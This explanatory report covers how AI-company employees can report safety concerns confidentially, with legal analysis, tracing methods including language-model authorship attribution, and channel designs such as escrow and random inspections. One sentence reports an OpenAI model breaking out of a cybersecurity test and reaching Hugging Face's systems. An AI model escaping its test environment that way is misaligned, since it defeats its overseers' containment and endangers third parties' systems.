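# Protecting the identity of AI company employees who report safety concerns

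## What does it mean to report in confidence, and why does it matter at AI companies?

Confidential reporting means disclosing wrongdoing or danger at an organisation to an office that is given the reporter's name and has a duty not to pass it on. Governments and companies have long taken confidential reports in fields like finance and public administration, where employees often learn of a problem before any inspector does and fear for their jobs if they speak up. Rules for companies that develop advanced AI are much newer, and lawmakers in the United States and the European Union are still working out who may report, to whom, and how much the employer may learn about the report.

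The reporter, usually called a whistleblower, may be a current or former employee or a contractor. The intake body is the office that first receives the report, whether or not it investigates. An internal channel leads to someone inside the company, such as a compliance department, or to a hotline that an outside contractor runs for the company. An external channel leads to a public authority or a legislature. Many reporters try one and then the other. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. Half of these people first reported inside their organisation, but by their last report more than four in five had gone outside it.

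In a fictional case, an evaluator works at a company that trains large AI models, and her team tests whether a new model would help someone make a biological weapon. The company publishes a summary that she believes understates what the test found. Twelve people, including her, saw the original results. She could be mistaken, since a colleague may have had a sound reason to discount some of the model's answers, but she thinks somebody outside the company should look at the results.

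### Anonymity, confidentiality and secrecy

The recipient of a confidential report knows who made it and has a duty not to reveal that person's name. People use "confidential" almost interchangeably with "anonymous", but the recipient of an anonymous report does not know who made it. "Confidential" can also describe a document, in which case it concerns who may read the information, whoever supplied it.

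The evaluator could have any one of these without the other two. If she posts the original results on a public website from an untraceable account, she is anonymous, but nobody has a duty to protect her name because nobody has it, and anyone can read the results, including people who want to make a biological weapon. If she gives her name to a state office that withholds it and publishes her findings, her name is confidential, but she is not anonymous and the contents are not secret. If she tells her manager that she is going to the authorities and gives the results, under her own name, to an official who must keep them from the public, the law protects the company's information but not her identity.

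Strict anonymity severely limits what the body receiving a report can record. Crimestoppers' *What is the difference between anonymity and confidentiality?* says that the British charity, which takes tips about crime, promises anonymity but expressly does not promise confidentiality. Its staff do not record even the caller's gender, location or relationship to the offender, and they cannot call the person back. Transparency International Estonia's *Confidential vs. anonymous reporting* gives this as the main practical difference, since an investigator can return to a confidential reporter with questions but usually cannot return to an anonymous one. In the evaluator's case, an official would have many questions, starting with which version of the model her team tested and how it scored the answers.

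A confidential report carries a different risk, because somebody holds the name and could leak it or be ordered to disclose it. Neither arrangement helps much if the contents point to the reporter anyway. Transparency International's guide *Open, confidential or anonymous reporting?* recommends that organisations warn reporters of this possibility without scaring them out of reporting. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), which sets minimum rules for protecting people who report breaches of EU law, applies the duty of confidentiality to the reporter's name and to other information from which someone could deduce it. A report that quotes the evaluator's original results would fall under that rule, since only twelve people could have written it.

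### Before and after the employer knows the name

Most whistleblower laws work by forbidding retaliation, which means dismissal, demotion, threats or other harm an employer inflicts on someone for reporting. This ban starts to matter once the employer knows, or thinks it knows, who reported. If the evaluator's manager takes her off biological testing, she can complain or sue, and a court may eventually give her the job back or award her money. Confidentiality protects her earlier, because a manager who cannot tell which of twelve people spoke to the authorities has no obvious person to punish, although he may guess, possibly wrongly. The European Union calls confidentiality of identity an "essential ex-ante measure to prevent retaliation" in the preamble to its 2019 directive.

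Prevention matters more where retaliation is hard to prove. The same preamble warns that employers will tend to present retaliation as something else. The EU therefore shifts the burden of proof. Once a reporter shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the employer must show that the two were unconnected. Such disputes have already arisen at AI companies. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections, and she denies the reason it gave. Outsiders have little way to tell who is right. Milder treatment is even harder to contest. One AI employee, in a survey answer quoted in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues,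 2025), expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination" from using official channels.

It is difficult to say how often retaliation happens. Beri and Baker found it in 57 to 67% of their 30 cases (the range reflects missing information), while only 13% of the reporters had sought anonymity. They caution that their lists favour famous cases, which probably explains the low share of anonymous ones. The same bias limits what can be inferred about confidentiality from the retaliation figure. A reporter whose name never came out is unlikely to appear on a list of notable whistleblowers, so the data mostly omit cases where confidential channels worked.

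The two kinds of protection can work in sequence, with the ban on retaliation as a fallback if the reporter's name comes out. The whistleblowing scholar A J Brown told a committee of the Australian Parliament that the law should also cover anonymous reporters. Brown argued that this creates no practical difficulty, because the legal protections only start to operate if the person's identity is later revealed.

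### What AI employees can see

Outsiders with access to a released model can test it, but they cannot test unreleased models or read a company's internal records of its own tests. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), which academics prepared at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom, lists safety practices and testing before release among the areas where developers are most opaque. It cites a 2024 index in which 14 major developers averaged 47% for openness about risks and 31% for openness about what they do to reduce them. Independent testing can provide only some of the missing information, because many companies' terms of service prohibit safety research and testers who go ahead may lose access.

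Some insiders have told journalists about things that outsiders would miss. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that advises people at AI companies, has collected 16 anonymous disclosures from the year to February 2026. In one from April 2025, insiders said that OpenAI had cut the safety evaluations of its flagship models from months to days, and had tested earlier versions of the models than the ones it released. AIWI worked from public sources and did not ask the companies to corroborate the accounts. But someone who had only the released model probably could not have discovered either of these things. The evaluator is in the same position as these insiders, because a reader of the published summary has nothing to compare it with.

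Much of what such employees might want to report is legal. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy, which may create a clear risk without breaking any law. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, by LawAI, a group that studies AI law, describes a case closer to the evaluator's work. In this hypothetical, internal tests show that a model gives extremely effective help with making biological weapons once a user gets around its safeguards, and the company releases it anyway. California's general whistleblower statute protects employees who report violations of a law or regulation, so it would not cover an employee who warned the government about this release unless the release itself broke one. Thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind raised much the same problem in their 2024 open letter,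 "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence".

Sayidali and colleagues consider a later example, from July 2026, when an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They conclude that the law is unclear on whether an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government body would have been protected. The answer depends partly on which state's law applies. LawAI notes that Illinois protects any employee who believes in good faith that an employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if the employee can't point to a violation. New York also protects some warnings about public danger, and California's AI statute, SB 53, protects some warnings of catastrophic risk.

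The evaluator's own case is borderline. She complains that the company published something misleading, which can be unlawful, for instance if investors relied on it. OpenAI employees made a similar argument in a 2024 complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US regulator of financial markets, saying the company had misled investors by failing to keep its public safety commitments. Wilson and colleagues point out the odd result that employees of a company that had promised nothing would have nothing to report. If the evaluator's company had published the alarming figures accurately and still released the model, the danger to the public would be no smaller, but she might have no violation to report.

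### Giving a trade secret to the government

To persuade an official, the evaluator will probably want to show the original results, which her company may regard as a trade secret. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. An employee who wrongfully discloses one can face a lawsuit or criminal charges. Test results may not always qualify, but few employees would want to risk their savings by relying on that. Wilson and colleagues suggest that a company's safety processes could be trade secrets, but that a finding of substantial risk "may not necessarily be" one.

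Congress dealt with part of the problem in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. The immunity that it created, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, frees a person from civil and criminal liability under federal and state trade-secret law on conditions about the recipient, the manner and the purpose:

- The recipient must be a federal, state or local government official, or an attorney. The secret may reach the official indirectly, for example through a lawyer.
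- The reporter must make the disclosure in confidence.
- The sole purpose must be to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

A person may also include the secret in a court filing if it is filed under seal, which keeps it out of the public record. Contractors and consultants have the same immunity as employees. The list of permitted recipients does not include journalists or, based on the wording, foreign regulators. The immunity also does not excuse someone who broke into files to get the information, so the evaluator, who saw the results as part of her job, is in a stronger legal position than a colleague who guessed a password.

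Peter Menell, a law professor at Berkeley, explained the immunity's design in *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). Officials and attorneys already have legal duties to keep such information confidential, so disclosing it to them should not harm the company commercially. In this statute, "in confidence" therefore refers to the contents of the disclosure. The immunity does not require the official to hide who disclosed the secret, so if the evaluator wants that protection, she has to find it in another law.

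The purpose condition requires only a suspected violation, apparently of almost any law. Foley & Lardner's *Defend Trade Secrets Act Immunization for Whistleblowers*, a law firm's note, describes a court that applied the immunity to an employee's discrimination claims. But the reporter must suspect the company of breaking some law, so a warning about a dangerous but lawful release seems to fall outside the immunity if it contains trade secrets. An Illinois employee who reports such a danger may have protection against dismissal under state law and still face a trade-secret claim that the federal immunity does not stop. The EU directive has a similar limit, allowing a reporter to disclose trade secrets where this is necessary to reveal a breach of the laws it covers.

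The immunity also does not address breach of contract, and AI companies commonly have staff sign nondisclosure agreements. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce these agreements against whistleblowers, but LawAI observes that an employee cannot count on this and that the agreement may deter her anyway. Wilson and colleagues quote another AI employee who knew of no government channel and believed that using one would have breached confidentiality agreements with the company. Employers are supposed to mention the immunity in any such contract, but one that doesn't loses only the right to exemplary damages and attorney fees if it later sues that employee over a trade secret.

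How well the immunity protects a reporter depends on when a court applies it. Timothy Loftus, a director at the insurer Unum, took boxes of company documents in 2016, days after the company's lawyers had interviewed him in an internal investigation, and gave documents to his own attorney. Unum sued him. Loftus asked the court to dismiss the trade-secret claims because of the immunity, but the court declined because it did not yet know what he had taken or whether he planned to use it for anything else. It ordered him to hand the documents over to the court and not to give any to third parties without permission. Menell thought the decision was plainly wrong, since Congress had meant to spare whistleblowers the lawsuit itself. The court in the discrimination case did dismiss the company's claim. But if other judges follow the Loftus approach, a reporter may have to prove in court that she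 is immune, against an employer that already knows who she is.

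## How can an employer identify a reporter who gave no name?

An employer can start tracing an anonymous report by listing everyone who could have made it. Each detail in the report may narrow this pool of possible reporters. In the evaluator's case, the pool starts with the twelve people who saw the original results. If her manager has no reason to suspect any one of them more than another, the probability that she is the reporter is 1 in 12, or about 8%.

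Suppose her report also mentions that the team ran the test a second time, which only four of the twelve knew. The employer can then rule out the other eight, and the probability that she wrote the report rises to 1 in 4. She may not realise how much this detail reveals, because she may not know which colleagues heard about the second run.

A reporting channel's rules can narrow the list of possible reporters before anyone reads the report. California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to offer an anonymous internal channel, but it guarantees access only to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* argues that companies can probably work out who made an internal report, and more easily if they keep other staff out of the channel. If a company does restrict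 its channel this way, a report might describe results that only twelve people saw. If all twelve are covered employees, the employer learns nothing from the restriction. If seven are engineers and lawyers whom the definition leaves out, the reporter must be one of the other five. The restriction narrows the list most when the report concerns something the whole company knew, because an open channel would have left every employee as a possible reporter.

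LawAI also sees an advantage in the restriction, since the people closest to the risks should make better-informed reports. The group may not be small, because on a broad reading it could include anyone who works on information security. But the statute does not explicitly bar a company from trying to identify who used the channel, the way the chief executive of Barclays once tried to identify the author of an anonymous letter.

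### Documents, logs and timing

If a report quotes a document or describes a meeting, the employer can list everyone who received the document or attended the meeting, then use other records to narrow the list. In 2017, for example, Reality Winner, a contractor for the National Security Agency, sent a classified document to a news outlet. She was leaking to journalists, not reporting to an authority, but an employer could trace a report in much the same way. According to an FBI agent's *Affidavit in support of arrest of Reality Leigh Winner* (2017), creases in the pages suggested that somebody had printed the document and carried it out by hand. The document had been published less than four weeks before the outlet got in touch. The agency checked who had accessed it in that time and found that six people had printed it.

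A second check, of those six people's desk computers, showed that Winner had been in e-mail contact with the outlet (Nextgov, *How U.S. Law Enforcement Caught Reality Winner*, 2017). According to BuzzFeed News' *A Federal Government Contractor Has Been Charged With Leaking To The Intercept*, she had been requesting a podcast transcript, so the e-mails that singled her out apparently had nothing to do with the leak. Winner was the right person and later pleaded guilty, but an innocent person among the six who had e-mailed the outlet about a podcast would have looked just as suspicious.

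A match in the logs may prove nothing by itself and still change the odds a good deal. Suppose that, of the four people who knew about the second run, the evaluator is the one who opened the results file on the evening before the report arrived. Her manager judges that the logs fit her as the reporter five times as well as they fit each of the other three. She then gets a weight of 5 and each of the others a weight of 1:

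5 / (5 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 5/8, or 62.5%

If *n* people are equally likely to be the reporter before a clue is considered, and the clue fits one of them *r* times as well as each of the others, the probability that this person is the reporter becomes *r* / (*r* + *n* − 1).

The calculation assumes that exactly one of the four made the report and that the manager had no earlier reason to suspect any of them. If the evaluator had already argued with him about the published summary, he would start with a higher probability that she was the reporter. If one of the four might have told an outsider about the second run, and the outsider is as plausible a reporter as each of the other three, her probability falls to 5/9. The two clues must also be separate pieces of evidence. If the manager's only evidence that she knew about the second run is that she opened the file, he would be counting one log entry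 twice. The weight of 5 is the hardest number to defend, because she may open that file every evening as part of her job, in which case the entry is almost no evidence that she made the report.

Removing her name from the report therefore does little to protect her in a team this small. In a company of 3,000 where everybody knew the facts, the same log entry would put the probability that she was the reporter at 5 in 3,004, or less than 0.2%, which is too low to be useful to her manager. Among four people, the probability is 5 in 8. Her manager can move her to another project without proof, and there is a 3 in 8 chance that he would be punishing the wrong person.

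Even without a log, an employer can use a report's timing to narrow down who sent it. A report that arrives the day after a tense meeting draws attention to the people who were in the room. If it arrives three months later, more people could have sent it, because news of the meeting has had time to spread.

### Leak hunts at technology companies

Some large technology companies already search for employees who pass information to outsiders. Fortune (2025) reported on a leaked memo from January 2025 in which Meta warned staff that it would take action against leakers, including dismissal. The following month Meta told Quartz that it had dismissed roughly 20 employees after an investigation, and that its ban on leaking applied "no matter the intent". The company did not describe what they had shared or with whom, so it is unclear whether any of them had raised a safety concern.

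OpenAI reportedly uses ChatGPT to look for the sources of leaks. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* relays an account in The Information, which rests on one person familiar with the matter. When a news article about the company's internal affairs appears, the security team reportedly gives the text to a version of ChatGPT that can access internal documents and employees' Slack and e-mail messages. The system then suggests which files or message channels contained the information and lists who had access to them. Nobody outside the company seems to know whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way. If the account is right, software now narrows the search from the whole staff to the twelve people who saw a set of results, and it could presumably do the same with the text of an anonymous report.

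Companies may also hold revealing records that they collected for another purpose. In April 2026 Meta began to log keystrokes, clicks and periodic screenshots on the work laptops of its US employees to train AI models, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta CTO Says He'd Like to Sue Leakers*. Meta says it never used the data for surveillance. It paused the programme in June, after a security review found that the data was accessible across roughly 45,000 internal database tables. Anyone who drafted a report on one of those laptops could have left a copy in the data.

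Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. Two of them had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. One of the three says OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, the research firm it had asked to audit the incident. Another says OpenAI's reason was that she had opened an executive's email, which it had given her access to for recruiting. All three deny leaking concerns about a new model to The Information, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no specific reasons, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

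Neither side has published enough for an outsider to judge the dispute. The three were not anonymous reporters, and OpenAI has not disclosed how it traced what they did. The dispute is relevant because rules on handling information give a company an ordinary reason to search its records, and allow it to dismiss someone without mentioning any report.

### Writing style

An employer could also compare the report with other writing by members of the pool. This used to take a skilled investigator many hours. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* that language models mainly make such work cheaper, since they rely on signals a good investigator would also recognise. Their software agent, which could search the web, tried to identify 338 users of the forum Hacker News from summaries of their posts with the direct identifiers removed. It named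 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, at $1 to $4 per profile. These users had openly linked their accounts to their real names, so they were probably less careful than someone who wants to stay hidden.

A second test in the same paper is closer to the evaluator's situation. Anthropic had published interviews with scientists about their use of AI after removing some identifying details. The agent apparently identified nine of the 33 scientists who talked about their past research, although Lermen and colleagues checked the matches by hand and could not be certain of them. People's descriptions of their own work can evidently identify them even after someone has edited the text for privacy.

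More recent models can often identify an author without the web search. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, without providing a list of candidates or writing samples. Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of 15,136 anonymous reviews from ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. The 3,342 reviewers' names had never been public, so the model could not have memorised the answers. A conference review is a specialist's critical assessment of technical work, so it is a reasonable stand-in for what the evaluator might write.

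Fable 5.2's success depends heavily on who the author is. It correctly attributed none of the reviews by people it rated as completely unfamiliar, and 76% of those by people it rated as most familiar. An evaluator who has published papers and posted online for years is therefore much easier to identify than a new colleague who has published nothing. The content of her writing can also help identify her, as well as its style. In a separate set of published reviews, the model named 80% of the reviewers who cited their own work and 17% of the rest.

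Longer texts are also easier to attribute, and a workplace report may be only a few paragraphs long. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote four out of 29 stories shorter than 500 words, compared with 13 out of 30 longer than 4,000. *AuthBench* (2026), a test of how well models match texts by the same author, shows a similar pattern. One model succeeded within its first five guesses 13.5% of the time for short documents and 54.3% of the time for very long ones.

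An employer has an easier task than the one Desai and colleagues set, because it already has a shortlist. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) tested this situation by asking human researchers and language models to pick a scientific paper's author from a few candidates whom a reviewer might suspect. The researchers chose correctly 11% of the time and the models 42%. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review of the field, reports that an older model, Llama 3, attributed film reviews and blog posts with about 85% accuracy when given one writing sample from each of ten authors.

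Identifying a writer seems to require writing samples or some earlier knowledge of the candidates. *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026) gave three open models no information about the candidates except their names. The best model was right 43.3% of the time with three candidates and 8.0% with fifteen, compared with 33.3% and 6.7% for random guessing. An employer would rarely lack samples, since it may hold years of messages and documents by every candidate.

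None of these experiments used workplace reports, and the 85% figure is probably too high for such reports. Bloggers are easier to tell apart because they write about different things, while the twelve people who saw the evaluator's results share a subject, a vocabulary and perhaps a template for writing up tests. The evaluator might also have had an AI model write her report. Desai and colleagues found that models could name the author of only 1 to 4% of the reviews that a detector labelled as AI-generated, though having a model reword a person's own text gave less protection.

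Even a poor style match, which no court should rely on, can matter when a suspicious manager adds it to other evidence. Suppose a model choosing among the four remaining people picks the right one only 40% of the time, and its mistakes are spread evenly over the other three. It would then name the evaluator with probability 0.4 if she wrote the report, and 0.2 if any one of the others did. If it names her, the odds that she wrote the report double from 5:3 to 10:3, which raises the probability from 62.5% to about 77%. This assumes that her style and the log entry are independent clues, which seems plausible here.

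### The questions an investigator asks

Even a report with few identifying details can expose the reporter once somebody acts on it. An official who asks the company for the results of the second run reveals knowledge of that run, and the company can work out who might have mentioned it. The employer can also interview all twelve people. The evaluator would then have to lie, refuse to answer or identify herself, and her manager may treat a refusal as another clue.

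Handwriting can also identify a reporter. While investigating the firm Pipeline Trading Systems, a lawyer at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) showed an executive a notebook containing notes on trades and meetings. According to a 2012 Wall Street Journal account, the executive recognised the handwriting of a trader he had once supervised and told his colleagues that this man was the whistleblower. The SEC denied exposing anyone. According to Compliance Week, it said Pipeline's executives already widely knew that the trader had approached the agency. It also said it had collected notes from six traders and used several sets in the questioning, so that no notebook revealed who was cooperating. In its letter, quoted in The Race to the Bottom's *The SEC and Whitleblowers*, the agency added that it had declined to confirm the whistleblower's identity and had treated his cooperation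 as confidential.

The two accounts conflict mainly over what the executives knew beforehand, which outsiders cannot check. If they knew nothing, six sets of notes would have left them with six possible reporters, and recognising the handwriting would have told them only whose notes the SEC held. If they already suspected the trader, the notebook could have strengthened that suspicion even though the SEC never confirmed his name.

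## How can a channel hide the reporter and still act on the report?

An official who never learns a reporter's name cannot reveal it to her company, but he also cannot call her to ask which version of the model her team tested. Intake bodies have several ways to question a reporter and check her account while knowing little or nothing about who she is. Most of these methods protect the report while it is being submitted, but hiding its existence is harder once somebody acts on it.

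### Questions and answers without a name

The simplest measure is an anonymous two-way mailbox. The evaluator writes her report on a website, which gives her a random code instead of asking for an e-mail address. An official reads the report and leaves questions on the site. She logs back in with the code to answer them, and the two can continue this way for months without exchanging contact details.

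AIWI's *Third Opinion* uses a mailbox of this kind to advise AI company staff who are unsure whether something they have seen is a problem. They send in a question, and AIWI finds independent experts, asks them and passes back their answers. Users can reach the mailbox only through Tor, a network that relays traffic through several computers so that a site cannot see where its visitors are connecting from. AIWI stores no e-mail addresses, so it cannot notify users of a reply and instead asks them to log in every day or two. It deletes a conversation after 21 days without activity.

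AIWI tells users to leave out confidential information and anything that would let a knowledgeable colleague recognise the source. The evaluator could ask what a developer ought to publish when a biological test gives worrying results, but she could not send the results. *Launching Third Opinion* gives one reason for this rule, which is that a court could force AIWI to hand over any conversation it had not yet deleted. A mailbox for actual reports can't avoid this risk by leaving out the details, because an official needs them and would probably have to keep them while the case is open.

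The mailbox hides the evaluator's name and her internet connection, but software on her own laptop or what she writes could still identify her. AIWI therefore advises people to use a private computer on a public network they do not regularly visit, and to have a language model running on that computer remove their writing style. Removing the style may help less than it seems to, since Desai and colleagues found that rewording a person's text protected its author less well than having a model write the text.

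A mailbox also works only if the reporter comes back. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025 through hotlines, websites and other channels. At the median organisation, 31% of anonymous reporters returned to the system at least once. That was a five-year high, but more than two-thirds would never have seen an investigator's question.

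### Leaving the name with somebody else

An office that takes the reporter's name can store it separately from the report. An intake officer gives the evaluator's report a case number and puts her name and phone number in another file, which only two or three people can open. The investigators see the report and the case number, and they send their questions through the intake officer. AIWI does something similar in a survey of AI insiders, where it stores any contact details separately from the answers.

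This arrangement keeps her name secret if someone steals the investigators' files or an investigator is careless. It does not help if a court orders the office to produce both files or if one administrator can open both. It can also expose her, because an investigator who doesn't know which of the twelve people wrote the report may show her manager the one page that points to her. He can't take the kind of care the SEC described in the Pipeline case, where it said it had used notes from several traders so that no notebook would reveal who was cooperating.

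A lawyer can hold the name instead. The evaluator tells the lawyer who she is and shows proof of her job. The lawyer removes details that could identify her, sends the report to the authority and relays any questions, so the authority has no name to leak. Beri and Baker recommend that an AI whistleblower office accept anonymous tips through lawyers as well as through an online platform. Legal privilege, which generally protects confidential conversations between a lawyer and a client about legal advice, makes it hard for the company to get the name from the lawyer. The lawyer can also tell the evaluator beforehand whether she is likely to have legal protection if her name comes out.

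Some organisations help reporters with the cost of a lawyer. Psst, a non-profit that supports insiders in technology companies and government, offers a free first consultation and aims to arrange it within five days. Psst says it needs some way to contact a reporter for privilege to apply, but she can stay anonymous even to its lawyers by giving them an encrypted e-mail address that does not contain her name. These steps do not limit what her company can find in its own records.

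The evaluator could also visit the official at a secure site, such as a government building with rooms for classified material. She would leave her phone at home and describe the results aloud or show them on paper, sending nothing over the internet. This might suit test results that would be dangerous in the wrong hands. But the official would see her face, the building may keep a visitor log, and a colleague may notice that she was away that afternoon. If she takes the results out of the office on paper, she may leave a trail like Reality Winner's.

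An interview attracts less attention if everyone has to attend one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists six ways for states to check compliance with rules on AI development, including whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff. It describes both as relatively simple, though of unclear effectiveness. If inspectors interviewed everybody who had worked on a test, the evaluator could raise her concern in her own interview, and her manager would know only that she had been interviewed like the other eleven.

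### Proof of employment without a name

An official who reads an anonymous report has to consider whether an employee wrote it, since a competitor or a prankster could have. The evaluator could send a photograph of her staff pass, but it shows her name. Trapp's *Selfhood in the Shadows* describes three alternatives that engineers at Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab prototyped for Psst in 2025.

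One prototype uses the company's own network. Large organisations have known blocks of internet addresses, so a website can often tell that a visitor is connecting from a particular company. Unfortunately the company can usually see which websites its staff visit. The prototype gets round this by disguising the destination:

1. The evaluator's browser opens an encrypted connection to a well-known website, which is all that her company's network can see.
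2. An instruction inside the encrypted part tells the delivery network behind that website to pass her message to Psst's server.
3. Psst's server checks that she is connecting from the company's network and sends back a signed token. The token states that an anonymous user was recently on that network.
4. She attaches the token to her report later.

The method does not work for small organisations without their own address blocks, and visitors may also be able to use a company's network and pose as employees. Trapp considers the risk of impostors fairly low at large technology companies, and expects the lawyers or journalists who read the reports to filter them out. A bigger problem is that Psst currently tells people to avoid work devices and work networks, but this method requires the evaluator to use a work network. If she used a work laptop that records keystrokes and screenshots, as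 Meta's did for a time, the method would not protect her identity.

Another prototype relies on a website that has already verified the reporter's work e-mail address, as LinkedIn does for some members. A browser extension produces a cryptographic proof of what LinkedIn sent to her browser, with her name and most of the address hidden. An official can see only that she controls an address at the company, and her employer sees nothing new. Former employees can also use this method if they confirmed the address before they left.

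The third prototype uses the digital signatures that mail servers attach to outgoing messages to help recipients spot forgeries. The tool generates a random grocery list, which the evaluator e-mails from her work account to her personal one. She then uploads the message. The signature shows that the message came from the company's server, and the list shows that she wrote it herself rather than receiving it from a colleague. But the company's mail system may well keep a copy, and a security team that knew about the tool could search for people who had e-mailed themselves grocery lists.

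These methods prove only where someone works, so a cook in the company's canteen could obtain the same proof as the evaluator. An official would find her report more convincing if she could prove she belonged to the testing team. But if that proof leaked, her employer could narrow its search from the whole staff to the team's twelve members.

### Waiting for a second report

The evaluator might be more willing to come forward if she knew a colleague was about to do the same. An information escrow holds her report unread until someone else reports the same problem, then releases both reports together. Psst's digital safe works in a similar way. She writes her concern on her own computer, which encrypts the text before sending it. Psst leaves the company's name and the area of work unencrypted so that its lawyers can look for matches. She can ask to speak to a lawyer straight away or only if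 there is a match. If someone else at her company deposits a concern about the same area, the lawyers decrypt the deposits of those who chose to wait for a match. They contact each person separately and do not tell either who the other is.

For now the evaluator has to trust Psst's lawyers, because they hold the key and could open her deposit early. Psst promises to fight any attempt to make it hand over deposits, but it might lose. Its co-founder Jennifer Gibson told TIME that she would like a secure language model to do the matching, so that even she could not see a deposit without a match.

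Trapp and her colleagues built a prototype that makes it much harder to open a report early. The evaluator's computer encrypts her report so that only the recipient can read it, then splits the encrypted text into fragments and sends them to servers run by different organisations. Suppose there are five servers, and any three fragments are enough to rebuild the text but one is useless by itself. When a second report arrives about the same company and subject, each server checks the match and releases its fragments to the recipient, who rebuilds and decrypts both reports. If one server's operator refuses to cooperate, the other four can still complete the release. If three operators conspired to release her report early, they would have only the encrypted text, which they could not read without the recipient's key.

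The matching is crude. In an example from the Applied Social Media Lab's *Identity Verification and Collective Safety with Psst*, reports match if they share a company and a label, such as "AI safety". At an AI company, two people could choose that label for unrelated problems. A proof of employment without a name also does not show, by itself, that two reports came from two people, so an impatient reporter might be able to deposit the same concern twice.

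Whether a second report ever arrives depends on how many people know about the problem and how willing they are to report it. Suppose each of the eleven colleagues who saw the evaluator's results has a 5% chance of using the same escrow within a year, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of them does so is:

1 − 0.95¹¹ ≈ 43%

If only three colleagues know the crucial fact, the probability falls to about 14%. The 5% is invented and may be too high. Gibson told GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, that 55 employees from more than one organisation had used a test version of the safe in Psst's first year. A concern about biological weapons may be too urgent to leave for a year, which is a good reason for Psst to let people skip the wait.

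A match makes the evaluator's account more credible and means she is not the only reporter, but it doesn't make her harder to find. If her company learns that two of the twelve people reported, the probability that she is one of them is 2 in 12, twice the probability with one reporter.

### Inspecting companies that nobody has reported

None of these measures hides the inspection that follows a report. If inspectors come only after a report, the company knows when they arrive that somebody reported something.

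*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) analyses this problem as a game with three players. The evaluator would be the monitor, who can send a message to an authority. The authority cannot verify the message but can use it to decide whether to intervene. Her manager does not see the message, but he does see any intervention and can threaten to punish her if one happens.

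If the authority intervenes only after a report, an employee who believes this threat keeps quiet, nobody intervenes and the manager never has to carry it out. If she reports anyway, he learns this from the intervention. An authority that follows up every report and does nothing otherwise may therefore receive few reports, and it could easily mistake the silence for good behaviour.

The authority can make the threat more expensive by sometimes intervening when nobody has reported anything. The manager would then sometimes have to punish an employee who had done what he wanted, or else let everyone see that he didn't mean it. An intervention also becomes weaker evidence that anybody reported. Suppose that 10% of firms have a report against them. The authority inspects all of these and 20% of the other firms, chosen at random. It therefore inspects 10% + (20% × 90%) = 28% of all firms, and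 the probability that an inspected firm has a report against it is:

0.10 / 0.28 ≈ 36%

Without random inspections, the probability that an inspected firm has a report would be 100%. If a fraction *q* of firms have a report and the authority also inspects a random fraction *s* of the rest, the probability is *q* / (*q* + *s*(1 − *q*)). When 10% of firms have a report, inspecting half of the others lowers the probability to 18%, and inspecting all of them lowers it to 10%, the same as before the inspector arrived.

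Random inspections make the evaluator harder to identify. If someone certainly made a report and twelve people could have done so, the probability that she did is about 8%. If random inspections mean there is only a 36% chance that anyone reported, her probability falls to 3%. Suppose her manager then finds a log entry that is five times as likely to exist if she made a report as if she didn't. The entry would raise her probability to 31% if a report were certain, but only to 13% with random inspections, because the most likely explanation is still that nobody reported anything.

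These figures hold only if random inspections look the same as those prompted by reports. An inspector who asks for the second run of one particular test reveals that there was a report, whatever the authority does elsewhere. To avoid this, inspectors would have to ask every company for all runs of all its biological tests. The timing also has to look random, since an inspection the morning after a heated meeting would be suspicious under any system.

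Random inspections also cost money and annoy companies that have done nothing wrong. In the example, the authority carries out nearly three times as many inspections as it has reports to follow up. Only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, so the total number of inspections might still be small. If there were ten such companies and a report against one, the authority would inspect that company and, on average, 1.8 of the others.

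An authority could save money by ignoring some reports. If it inspected half of the firms with a report and 10% of the others, the probability that an inspected firm had a report against it would still be 36%, with half as many inspections. In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2024) suggest starting with a low level of enforcement like this, adding noise until people are willing to complain, and then increasing enforcement without changing how much it reveals about who complained. That is reasonable while an authority is learning how much protection people need, but much harder to accept if an ignored report is about help with biological weapons.

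### An experiment with altered answers

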